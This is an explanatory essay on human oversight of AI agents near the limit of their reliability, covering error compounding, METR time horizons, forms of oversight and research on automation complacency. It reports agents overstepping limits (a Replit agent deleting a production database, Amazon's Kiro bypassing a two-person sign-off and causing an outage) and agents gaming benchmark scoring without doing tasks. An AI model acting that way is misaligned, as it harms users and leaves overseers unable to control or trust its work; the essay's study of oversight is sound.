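# Human oversight of AI products deployed at the limit of their reliability

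## What it means to deploy an AI product at the limit of its reliability

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task in many steps. It opens files, writes and runs code, fills in forms, sends messages, and reports when it has finished. Businesses use agents for programming, research and office work, and because agents make mistakes, somebody usually has to check them. Human oversight means that a person monitors, approves, corrects or overrides what an automated system does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the European Union's AI Act treats oversight as a main safeguard for high-risk systems, and that AI vendors tell their customers to check what the products produce. Psychologists and engineers have studied oversight for decades in cockpits and control rooms, where trained operators watched machines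 simpler than AI agents.

In a hypothetical finance department, an agent matches supplier invoices to purchase orders and writes small scripts that enter the results into the accounts. It gets nine tasks in ten right. A clerk reviews each task and either accepts it or sends it back. With forty tasks a day, the clerk can expect about four bad ones. Some will be obvious, such as a script that crashes. Others will be silent defects, errors that leave the output looking complete and passing the visible checks. For example, the agent might match an invoice to the wrong order because both were for the same amount. The clerk is the overseer, the person expected to notice and correct the system's errors. The overseer is often also the user who set the task, but in a large firm they may be different people.

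If the agent failed half the time, the department would check everything or stop using it. If it failed once in a hundred thousand tasks, the clerk would find almost no errors. The agent gets nine in ten tasks right, so most checks find nothing, but skipping them lets four errors a day into the accounts.

### Reliability of an action and of a task

Reliability is the share of actions or tasks in a stated class that a system gets right. An action is one step, such as editing a file or querying a database. A task is the whole job someone assigns. A system's reliability on actions can differ greatly from its reliability on tasks.

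Suppose a task takes n actions, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single wrong action spoils the task. If errors are independent, the agent completes the task correctly with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and n = 50, this is about 0.61, so an agent that errs on one action in a hundred fails about four such tasks in ten. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a harsher case, in which 0.95 per step over twenty steps leaves a 36 per cent chance of success. To get nine in ten of its fifty-step tasks right, the agent needs a per-action reliability of about 0.998, or one error in roughly 475 actions.

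Real errors are not independent, and agents usually do better on long tasks than the formula predicts because hard steps tend to fall in the same tasks. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half its tasks and has a per-action reliability of 0.98 on the other half. The average over all actions is still 0.99, but the share of fifty-step tasks completed correctly rises to about 0.68. Agents can also notice and repair a failed step, although the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the things that leading systems struggled with in February 2026. But if later steps are harder than early ones, a value of p measured on short tasks will overstate performance on long ones. The formula is useful for showing how fast small error rates add up, but it is a poor way to predict how a particular agent will perform.

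METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides direct evidence of the clustering. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures how long a task AI agents can complete, defining a task's length as the time a human expert needs. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks of a little over two hours. But among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs six attempts at each task. If every attempt had been a fair coin toss, GPT-5 would have passed all six on only one task in 64.

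### The reliability frontier

A system's reliability frontier is the hardest or longest class of task on which its success rate is still acceptable to its users. Formally, if tasks are sorted into classes by a stated measure of difficulty d, the frontier is the largest d for which R(d) ≥ a, where R(d) is the share of class d that the system gets right and a is the lowest share its users will accept. A firm deploys a product at the limit of its reliability when much of the work it gives the product is in or near the frontier class.

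METR's measurements are frontiers of this kind, where d is task length and the acceptance level is 0.5 or 0.8. The definition does not require R to fall steadily as tasks get harder. AI performance is "jagged", as Bengio and colleagues put it, so an agent may pass difficult tasks and fail simpler ones. A two-hour frontier therefore does not guarantee good work on every shorter task.

An average success rate can hide a type of task the agent does badly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports success rates from inside OpenAI that vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79 per cent of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model. Without human help, they finished 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours. They failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

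Suppose the finance department's agent gets a similar mixture of tasks. Of every 100, 90 are routine, and it gets 97 per cent of those right; ten are complex, and it gets 25 per cent of those right. Its overall success rate is 89.8 per cent, but the complex tasks account for 7.5 of the 10.2 expected errors. By the definition above, the complex class lies beyond the frontier of any user who wants better than one success in four, even though the average is high. A clerk who knows only the average will spread attention evenly and so give most of it to routine tasks, where errors are rare. The classes must therefore be drawn narrowly enough that their own averages don't hide such differences. METR (2026) drew a similar lesson from enlarging its own collection of tasks, which showed the importance of defining the distribution of tasks one wishes to measure.

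Two agents can also share a frontier but need different oversight, because the frontier measures how often an agent fails and not how well a person can foresee which tasks will fail. Suppose one agent fails on every invoice in a foreign currency, which make up a tenth of the total, and another fails on a tenth of invoices with no pattern anyone can find. Both have a reliability of 0.9. Once the clerk spots the first agent's currency problem, those invoices can be treated as a separate class with a reliability of zero, and a colleague can do them by hand. With the second agent, the clerk has to check every invoice. GPT-5's results put it somewhere between these extremes. The outcome was nearly certain for two thirds of the tasks near its horizon, but a user who runs a task once can't tell whether it is one of them.

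The reliability frontier also depends on the user's tolerance for error. Someone who wants a throwaway script to tidy a spreadsheet may accept a reliability of 0.8, while a colleague who asks the same agent for a payroll script may insist on 0.99. The curve R(d) is the same for both, but the payroll user's frontier is at much shorter tasks. Finding the frontier therefore requires knowing the work and the user as well as the model.

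### Why products end up near the frontier

The reliability a user will accept depends a good deal on how much time and effort it takes to check the output. Suppose a person takes time T to do a task alone and time v to check an agent's version, and redoes the task whenever the check finds an error. If the agent is right with probability R, delegating takes v + (1 − R)T on average, which is less than T whenever R is greater than v/T. If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the task, even an agent that is right a quarter of the time saves labour, which helps explain why sensible people give agents work that the agents often get wrong. This calculation assumes that the check finds every error. Errors that slip through can do damage, so v/T is only the lowest reliability at which delegation could make sense.

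Users will probably delegate harder tasks as models improve. When a new model is more reliable on the tasks a user already delegates, it may also become reliable enough to meet the user's threshold on harder ones. The user then has a reason to delegate those too, so part of the improvement goes toward widening the scope of the work. Sellers arguably encourage this, since it is easier to advertise a new kind of work than fewer mistakes on the old kind.

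OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes such a shift among the company's own researchers, whose agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. OpenAI also defines its goals by scope. It announced that it had reached its target of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes a task length but no error rate. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

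The same account also gives evidence against a complete drift to the limit of reliability. OpenAI found that its agents were succeeding more often, even as their tasks became more complex. If users always gave agents harder tasks until the agents were barely good enough, success rates would stay flat as difficulty rose. The rise in both suggests that delegation lags behind capability, or that the researchers now tolerate fewer failures. People at OpenAI also keep some of the hardest work for themselves, such as setting research priorities and judging which results to pursue. Much other work, such as processing invoices, has a fixed scope and doesn't get harder from year to year, so a better model makes fewer mistakes on it.

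The drift is thus plausible, but there is little evidence of it. OpenAI's researchers increased their use of agents faster than the company's other teams did, so they are hardly typical even of OpenAI. The argument applies best to heavy users of general-purpose agents, and much less well to a narrow product with a settled job.

### How reliable agents are now

For each agent, METR fits a curve of the probability of success against the time a human expert needs for the task. The agent's 50 per cent and 80 per cent time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those probabilities. They measure task difficulty, not how long the agent works; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Metavert took the following values from METR's data file in October 2026,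 with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model and release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
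| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Stronger models have appeared since April. In November METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. METR had models design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended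 work.

Individual time horizon estimates are uncertain, but their trend is more reliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, because the task collection has few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of those are guesses. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks used for the table. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between individual people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, about four months on METR's current fit, changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of that analysis.

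Success on a benchmark also needs checking. Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 per cent of the recorded successes illegitimate, because the agent had satisfied the scoring program without properly doing the task. The problem was so bad with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that METR declined to endorse any estimate of the model's time horizon, which was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. An overseer who trusts a passing test can be misled in the same way, on a smaller scale.

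Office work is even further from these conditions. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them. METR found that the same agents perform substantially worse when it scores their work holistically. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's capabilities index, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) estimates that the 80 per cent horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as those for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those for Google's. These estimates rely on converting scores from a general capability index into horizons, so their size is doubtful, but their direction agrees with what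 METR and Epoch found. An overseer can run an automatic test of success where one exists, so people have the most to do on work without such a test, and the published figures are least informative about that work.

### What the gap between the horizons means for an overseer

Across the models in the table, the 80 per cent horizon is roughly four to ten times shorter than the 50 per cent one. A manager who sees a headline figure of 17 hours for Mythos Preview and gives it jobs of two working days should expect it to get about half of them wrong. For it to get four in five right, the manager would have to keep the jobs to about three hours.

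METR finds that an agent's 80% and 50% time horizons, the task lengths at which it succeeds 80% and 50% of the time, follow very similar trends. This implies a roughly constant ratio between them, so the gap in hours grows as the horizons lengthen. For Opus 4.5, the range between the two horizons was 49 minutes to about five hours of human work. For Mythos Preview, five months later, it was three to 17 hours. On tasks in this range, the agent succeeds often enough to tempt people to rely on it but fails between a fifth and half of the time, and each task is now a larger piece of work for someone to check.

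The finance department's nine-in-ten success rate is higher than both levels for which METR publishes time horizons. METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length, so the two published points determine the curve. Extrapolating it to 90 per cent gives about 68 minutes for Mythos Preview and about 18 minutes for Opus 4.6. METR publishes no 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason for caution about short horizons. Its re-analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems found that the difficulty of a task for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily with each multiple of length outside that range. The 18 minutes for Opus 4.6 falls within the flat range, where a small change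 in the success rate corresponds to a large change in task length. Even with this imprecision, a user who wants nine in ten must choose much shorter tasks than the headline horizon suggests, or plan for a lot of checking.

### Three forms of oversight

An overseer can approve actions beforehand, watch the work in progress, or review the result, and many deployments mix the three. In the finance department, the agent might stop and ask before it changes a supplier's bank details. Alternatively, the clerk might follow its steps on a screen as it works through a batch, or review the batch only when it is done.

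Whoever sets up the agent decides how much it does between points of human involvement, and this limits what the overseer can do later. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 documented incidents with deployed agents and sorted them into twelve kinds of failure. All twelve occurred both where the user took part in every step and where the agent took the lead. The incidents differed in what people could know, see, stop and undo, which depended on how much the agent completed before a person was next involved. They show how each form of oversight can fail, but not how often each works, because they come from public repositories, which collect the failures that drew attention.

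Review comes too late for an action that nobody can reverse. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's production database, and the founder learned of it afterwards. Reviewing only the output also misses things the agent did to produce it. The clerk may see a correctly matched ledger and no sign that the agent altered a supplier's record to make it match. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct once it passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual functions.

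Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions in advance can prevent harm, provided the agent cannot bypass the approval step. Amazon's agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off required for production changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Approval also demands many small decisions, and Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. An overseer who watches the agent work can catch a mistake early and stop the run, but the agent produces plans, commands and intermediate results faster than most people can read them.

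Because errors compound, approving individual actions and reviewing finished tasks are very different jobs, even with the same agent. With 0.99 reliability per action and fifty actions per task, as before, someone who approves every action sees long runs of harmless requests, with one bad request in a hundred on average. Someone who reviews finished tasks sees about four in ten with an error somewhere in the fifty actions. The base rate, meaning how often the condition to be detected occurs, is therefore about forty times higher for the reviewer.

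### The outcomes of a check and the errors that remain

Any single check, in any of these forms, ends in one of four ways.

| | Overseer objects | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Work is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Work is right | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The detection rate is the share of a system's errors that the overseer notices: hits divided by hits and misses together. The uncaught-error rate is the share of all tasks that end with an error nobody corrected. If the overseer corrects every error he or she detects, the two are linked by a simple formula:

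uncaught-error rate = (1 − reliability) × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose the finance department's agent does 1,000 tasks at a reliability of 0.9, and the clerk has a detection rate of 0.6. There are 100 errors, of which the clerk catches 60 and misses 40. The uncaught-error rate is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, or four tasks in a hundred. Suppose also that the clerk wrongly objects to 5 per cent of the 900 good results, which makes 45 false alarms. The clerk then sends back 105 tasks in total, and the formula does not include the effort wasted on the 45 good ones. Of the 895 tasks the clerk accepts, 40 are wrong, or about one in 22.

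The department could halve the rate of uncaught errors to 2 per cent by finding an agent with a reliability of 0.95, or by raising the clerk's detection rate to 0.8, if the other factor stays the same. But a clerk who sees fewer errors may check less than the error rate and the stakes warrant, which researchers call complacency. Some of the gain from the better agent would then be lost.

The clerk can also notice an error but fail to correct it. If the clerk notices 60 errors but repairs only 45 of them properly, 55 of the thousand tasks end up wrong, and the error rate is 5.5 per cent rather than the 4 per cent the formula gave.

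Applying the formula also requires care when the work mixes routine and complex tasks. The agent described earlier gets 97 per cent of 90 routine tasks right and 25 per cent of ten complex ones. A clerk who catches 60 per cent of the errors in both classes leaves about 4.1 errors in every hundred tasks. If the clerk instead concentrates on the complex tasks, catching 90 per cent of the errors there and only 30 per cent of those in the routine tasks, about 2.6 errors remain, most of them in the routine work.

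## Complacency in watching a system that usually works

A clerk who stops opening invoices because the agent usually gets them right shows what aviation psychologists call complacency. The word first described an attitude. In 1976 the coding manual for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a collection of incident reports, defined it as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance" when someone wrongly assumes that all is well. Later researchers defined it by behaviour instead. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire on the subject, lists three elements that most definitions share: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. Complacency is closely related to automation bias, in which a person accepts a system's wrong answer instead of looking for evidence. Parasuraman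 and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, trace both partly to how people divide their attention.

Whether someone is complacent depends largely on how much checking the task requires. A clerk who opens half of the invoices may be complacent if a wrong payment costs thousands of pounds, but sensible if the bank reverses mistakes free of charge. Many experiments don't set a standard for how much checking is enough. They compare people who have automation with people who do the same job by hand, or compare two groups whose automation behaves differently, and treat the lower detection rate as the sign of complacency.

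### The cockpit experiments

The best-known evidence comes from a simulated cockpit on a desktop computer. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults three tasks to do at once, each in its own window. The participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level, and looked after four gauges with the help of software that did most of that work.

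The pointer on one of the gauges shifted away from the middle sixteen times every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments. If the software detected the fault, a red light came on and the software corrected it in four seconds. If the software missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press the key for that gauge. The fault cleared by itself after ten seconds, so the participant had to respond before then.

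One group had software that caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block. For half of this group it caught 14 of the 16, a reliability of 87.5 per cent, and for the other half it caught nine, or about 56 per cent. In the other group, the software alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. Both groups therefore had an average of four and a half faults per block to catch by hand. Each person did four half-hour sessions, and for the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the software off to simulate a complete breakdown.

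Participants first practised all three jobs by hand. The experimenters then told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because software would watch the gauges. They also said that the software was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

In the journal paper that followed, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people caught 33 per cent of the software's failures when its reliability was constant and 82 per cent when it alternated. The two groups performed roughly equally at first, and the large gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When the software shut down completely, the constant-reliability group improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

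In a second experiment, which brought the total to 40 participants, watching the gauges was the only task. People caught nearly every failure, whether or not the software's reliability was constant. The shifted pointers were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when they had two other tasks to do.

The experimenters had predicted the difference between the groups from the work of the psychologist Ellen Langer. She argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that the view hardens each time they encounter it again in the same way. People have no reason to reconsider their view of software that performs identically for 100 minutes, but they do if it gets noticeably worse every other block.

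The experimenters had told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, which partly explains why they neglected the gauges. But everyone had the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain why the alternating group did so much better. The comparison between the groups is therefore stronger evidence than either detection rate alone, and 33 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how many errors people catch in general.

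### How much the level of reliability matters

Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in how much people watched the gauges, whether their software caught 14 of 16 faults or nine. This surprised them, since one would expect people to watch less when the software is more reliable. But the experiment had only 24 people, so each half of the constant group had about six, and a comparison that small could easily miss a real effect.

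May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) varied the reliability again and found, as expected, that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even at low reliability, they caught fewer than people who monitored by hand. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson modelled how often an operator should look at the automated task and applied the model to earlier data. People with constant, highly reliable automation had the worst pattern of looking under this model.

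A larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people watch several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 per cent. Participants detected failures at much the same rate on every display, and eye tracking showed that they divided their gaze about equally. The researchers conclude that people by default trust or distrust the system as a whole rather than each part separately.

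The two sets of results may be compatible. Someone who works with a single system for a long time can learn roughly how reliable it is, and may relax if it is very reliable. Someone watching three displays side by side has to learn the reliability of each one separately, and the participants seem not to have done this. A manager who puts one clerk in charge of three agents can't assume that the worst agent will get the most scrutiny.

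The kind of failure mattered more than the reliability of the display. Participants failed to notice the automation's misses, where it overlooked something, about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. A miss, unlike a false alarm, puts nothing on the screen for a person to question. Silent defects in an agent's work are similar, so the clerk has to look for them.

### A single failure after a long run of success

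Equipment in a real cockpit fails far less often than twice in ten minutes, so several researchers have made the automation fail only once. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) placed the failure at different points in a half-hour session, and fewer people caught it in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. De Waard and colleagues (1999) had 20 people ride in a simulated car on an automated highway. When the system failed to keep a safe distance from another vehicle, only half took over the controls.

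In Sibley, Devlin and colleagues' *Near-Perfect Automation* (2021), the automation made two mistakes in 40 minutes, one miss and one false alarm. Of the 73 people watching its three search feeds, 34 per cent caught the miss and 67 per cent caught the false alarm. Each person had only one chance to catch each mistake, so the results don't measure how often any one person would catch such a failure. With 73 people, the margin of error on the 34 per cent runs from about 24 to 46 per cent.

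Afterwards, people who had noticed the failures trusted the system less, while those who had missed them trusted it more. This is to be expected, since an unnoticed error looks like a success. If an agent has reliability R and its overseer notices a share d of its errors, the agent appears to succeed on a share 1 − (1 − R)d of tasks. For example, if an agent is right nine times in ten and a clerk catches a third of its errors, the clerk will see about one error in every thirty tasks. The clerk then has reason to check less, and so catches fewer errors and trusts the agent even more.

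Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, followed people for longer. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching a display for failures, and in the second of two studies the automation failed just once over three sessions. People kept getting worse at monitoring highly reliable systems as they gained experience with them, and they also did worse when the monitoring was more complex. Parasuraman and colleagues had found a similar effect of complexity in a side experiment, in which they fully automated one of the three cockpit jobs and introduced occasional deviations into its performance. People reported half of the deviations in the joystick task but only a quarter of those in the complicated fuel task. This result is only suggestive, because six people supervised each job and they reported the deviations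 from memory.

If a long run of success makes people complacent, they should be more likely to miss the first failure than later ones. Researchers call this the first-failure effect. Some experiments found a sharp difference between the first failure and later ones, while others found little or none. The cockpit experiments show that people can monitor poorly even after encountering many failures. Everyone in the constant group had at least two failures to catch in every block, yet their detection rate stayed low the whole time the software was running.

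### Attention, trust and expertise

Competition for attention explains much of this. People monitored the gauges almost perfectly when they had nothing else to do, but badly when they also had to manage a joystick and fuel tanks. Foroughi and colleagues also found that people caught fewer failures under high workload. On this account, an automated task is the easiest to drop because ignoring it usually does no harm.

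Trust is the other common explanation, and people who trust automation more do monitor it less well. Bailey found this in both studies. But a correlation can't show which came first, since careless monitors notice fewer failures and so have less reason to distrust the automation. Better evidence comes from a simulated air traffic control study, *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (2023), in which Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues gave some participants automation that failed once. They used instructions to vary how reliable participants expected the automation to be. Participants were better at catching the failure when it came at a time they expected the automation to be less reliable. The automation's actual record up to that point was the same, so the expectation must have made the difference.

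In Bowden and colleagues' experiment, people with automation reported a lighter workload and feeling less engaged, but their performance on their other tasks did not improve. It should have improved if they were neglecting the automated task in order to do the others better. Some of the attention that automation frees thus seems not to go into useful work, which fits poorly with the idea that busy operators are shifting their priorities.

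Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting courses. When the aid missed a conflict, the controllers were worse at spotting it than when they worked without the aid. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed such studies, including some with pilots, and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. When a system works during practice, people mostly learn that it is reliable. The evidence on simple practice does not rule out that deliberately exposing trainees to failures could help.

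### Misses that come from fatigue or rarity

People also miss things for reasons unrelated to automation. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people who watch for faint, infrequent signals get worse at it over time. This vigilance decrement occurs even when the watcher has no machine to rely on. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* distinguishes it from complacency, which comes from thinking a system more competent than it is. The cockpit experiments separate the two fairly well. Both groups worked for the same length of time, so tiredness alone can't explain the gap between 33 and 82 per cent. But in the studies with a single late failure, fatigue and complacency are hard to tell apart.

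A more serious rival explanation is that people miss things because they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in simulated baggage images, without any automation, and varied how often a target was present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that searchers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. This was not quite the old vigilance problem, because the signals in vigilance experiments are fleeting, while a screener's image stays up until the screener moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. Trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking for road hazards have all shown the effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

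Signal detection theory separates a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell targets from everything else) from their criterion (how much evidence they need before reporting a target). Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence to report one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

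A raised criterion is not always a mistake. Write d′ for sensitivity, p for the base rate of errors, M for the cost of missing one, and F for the cost of a false alarm. In the standard model, the criterion that keeps the average cost lowest is

c = ln[(1 − p)F / (pM)] / d′

where zero favours neither answer and a positive value favours accepting the work. Take a clerk with a sensitivity of 2. If half of the invoices are wrong and both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best criterion is zero, and the clerk catches 84 per cent of the errors while objecting to 16 per cent of the good work. If only one invoice in ten is wrong, the best criterion rises to 1.1. The clerk now catches 46 per cent of the errors and objects to about 2 per cent of the good work. The clerk is no less able than before, and makes fewer wrong decisions overall. But if a missed error costs nine times as much as a false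 alarm, the best criterion goes back to zero, and a clerk who catches 46 per cent is letting far too much through.

Some experiments have found a weaker effect of rarity, or none. Part of the effect can come from motor habit, as people who repeatedly press "absent" start to press it too soon. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let searchers take back a hasty answer, the effect largely disappeared. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts this explanation for some circumstances but calls the effect in general very robust. Searchers who are told "correct" after nearly every "absent" quickly learn how rare targets are. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when searchers got feedback after every trial. They also describe experiments on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells in which rarity raised the criterion only when people got such feedback.

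Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different account in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They analysed 60 people who searched for a coloured T among Ls, with the target present on either 10 or 50 per cent of 1,420 trials. After a quarter of the trials, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. In most of their analyses, the researchers attributed most of the extra misses among rare targets to mind wandering. If that were the main cause everywhere, sensitivity should fall as targets become rarer, but Caruso and colleagues found no consistent fall. However, Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback, and the shift in criterion tends to be smaller without it, so inattention could explain a larger share of the misses in their study. They also observed mind wandering without manipulating it, so they can't establish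 that it caused the misses.

An overseer who never looks at the gauge may need a reason to look, while one who looks, sees something slightly odd and lets it pass may need a lower threshold for objecting. The cockpit experiments don't always show which of these happened, because a high-reliability system also produces fewer failures to find. But the rarity of failures can't be the whole explanation, since the constant and alternating groups had the same average number to catch.

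### Whether complacency explains anything

Some critics think complacency is not a useful scientific concept. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) use it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that researchers have adopted without making it precise. They argue that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts, that no observation could prove it false, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. For example, an accident investigator might explain a missed warning by saying that the pilot was complacent, when the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning. Dekker and Hollnagel would rather study what people do than guess at their states of mind.

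The three-part definition partly answers this objection. It requires evidence of how people monitored as well as what they missed, and researchers can collect the two separately. Sibley and colleagues recorded eye movements and found that the people who caught the failures had looked longer at the central feed and returned to it more often. Such a study could have found no link between looking and catching failures, so the claim that people miss failures because they monitor too little is falsifiable.

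The reply works less well for the original experiments, because the 1992 report contains no record of where people looked. Its evidence for complacency is missed faults, after excluding explanations such as slower responses and a difference in ability between the groups. That is better than an accident investigator's guess, but it is the same kind of inference. It is safest to use "complacency" to mean only checking too little, and to explain why someone does it by something else, such as workload, expectations or the number of errors the person has noticed.

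### Whether it is rational to look less

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a different criticism, that missing a failure doesn't show complacency. A person with several things to watch should look at each as often as its behaviour warrants, and a very reliable system warrants few looks. Even someone who follows the best possible schedule will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the system fails. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out the best schedule and find that the person looked less often than it requires.

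On the gauges, for example, a fault that the software misses stays visible for ten seconds. Suppose one glance takes in all four gauges. A person who glances every ten seconds will catch every fault, and one who glances every 30 seconds will catch about a third, close to the detection rate of the constant group. When the software misses two faults per ten minutes, the person catches a fault on about one glance in 30. When it misses seven, the person catches one on about one glance in nine. If catching a fault is worth more than the effort of 30 glances, the person should look every ten seconds at either reliability. If it is worth less than the effort of nine, the person shouldn't look at all. The best schedule depends on the software's reliability only when the value of catching a fault is between those two.

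This simplified calculation shows how Bagheri and Jamieson could find that the best pattern of looking in their model was the same whatever the automation's reliability. They also found that the people with constant, reliable automation, whose pattern was the least efficient, became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient, so Bagheri and Jamieson doubt that it explains the poor monitoring. Bailey's participants, by contrast, got worse at detection with experience, but those experiments didn't measure how efficiently they looked.

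The 1992 report contains the strongest evidence that people in the cockpit looked too little. The alternating group caught far more faults than the constant group, and Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on the joystick or fuel tasks. If the extra glances had no downside for the alternating group, the constant group could have made them too. A study of 24 people could have missed a downside, and joystick scores may not reflect the effort of paying attention. Still, anyone who argues that the constant group behaved rationally has to explain how it benefited from looking less.

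Moray and Inagaki's main point still holds, however, and employers can apply it more easily than laboratory researchers can. Suppose an uncaught error in an invoice takes an hour to fix later, and a check finds 60 per cent of errors. If an agent gets nine in ten invoices right, a check saves 0.1 × 0.6 × 60 minutes, or 3.6 minutes on average, so a two-minute check is worth doing. If the agent gets 99 in 100 right, the same check saves only about 22 seconds, and a clerk who stops checking is not complacent. But if an uncaught error from this more accurate agent takes ten hours to fix, the check again saves 3.6 minutes on average, and stopping would be a mistake.

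The clerk can only judge how much to check by knowing the agent's error rate. If the agent fails once in ten tasks but the clerk catches only a third of the errors, the clerk may believe that it fails once in thirty. The clerk may then reason correctly from that figure and still check too little. Telling the clerk to be more careful would not address the problem, which is that the clerk has the wrong error rate.

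### Watching an agent instead of a gauge

The cockpit experiments apply best to an overseer who watches an agent work while doing something else. A programmer who answers messages while an agent edits files in another window divides their attention much as the participants with the joystick did. Software that missed one fault in eight was unrealistic for aviation, but its failure rate is close to that of the finance department's agent, which gets one task in ten wrong. But the clerk encounters only about four errors a day, while participants with the more reliable software had two every ten minutes.

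A clerk who reviews finished work is more like a baggage screener. The invoice stays on the screen until the clerk accepts it, so the clerk can still catch an error after a momentary lapse. How often errors occur then matters a good deal. In most of the experiments on rare targets, the targets appeared 2 to 5 per cent of the time, which is less often than an agent near the limit of its reliability gets a task wrong. Someone who approves individual actions may see only one bad request in a hundred, and at that rate Wolfe's searchers missed 30 per cent of targets.

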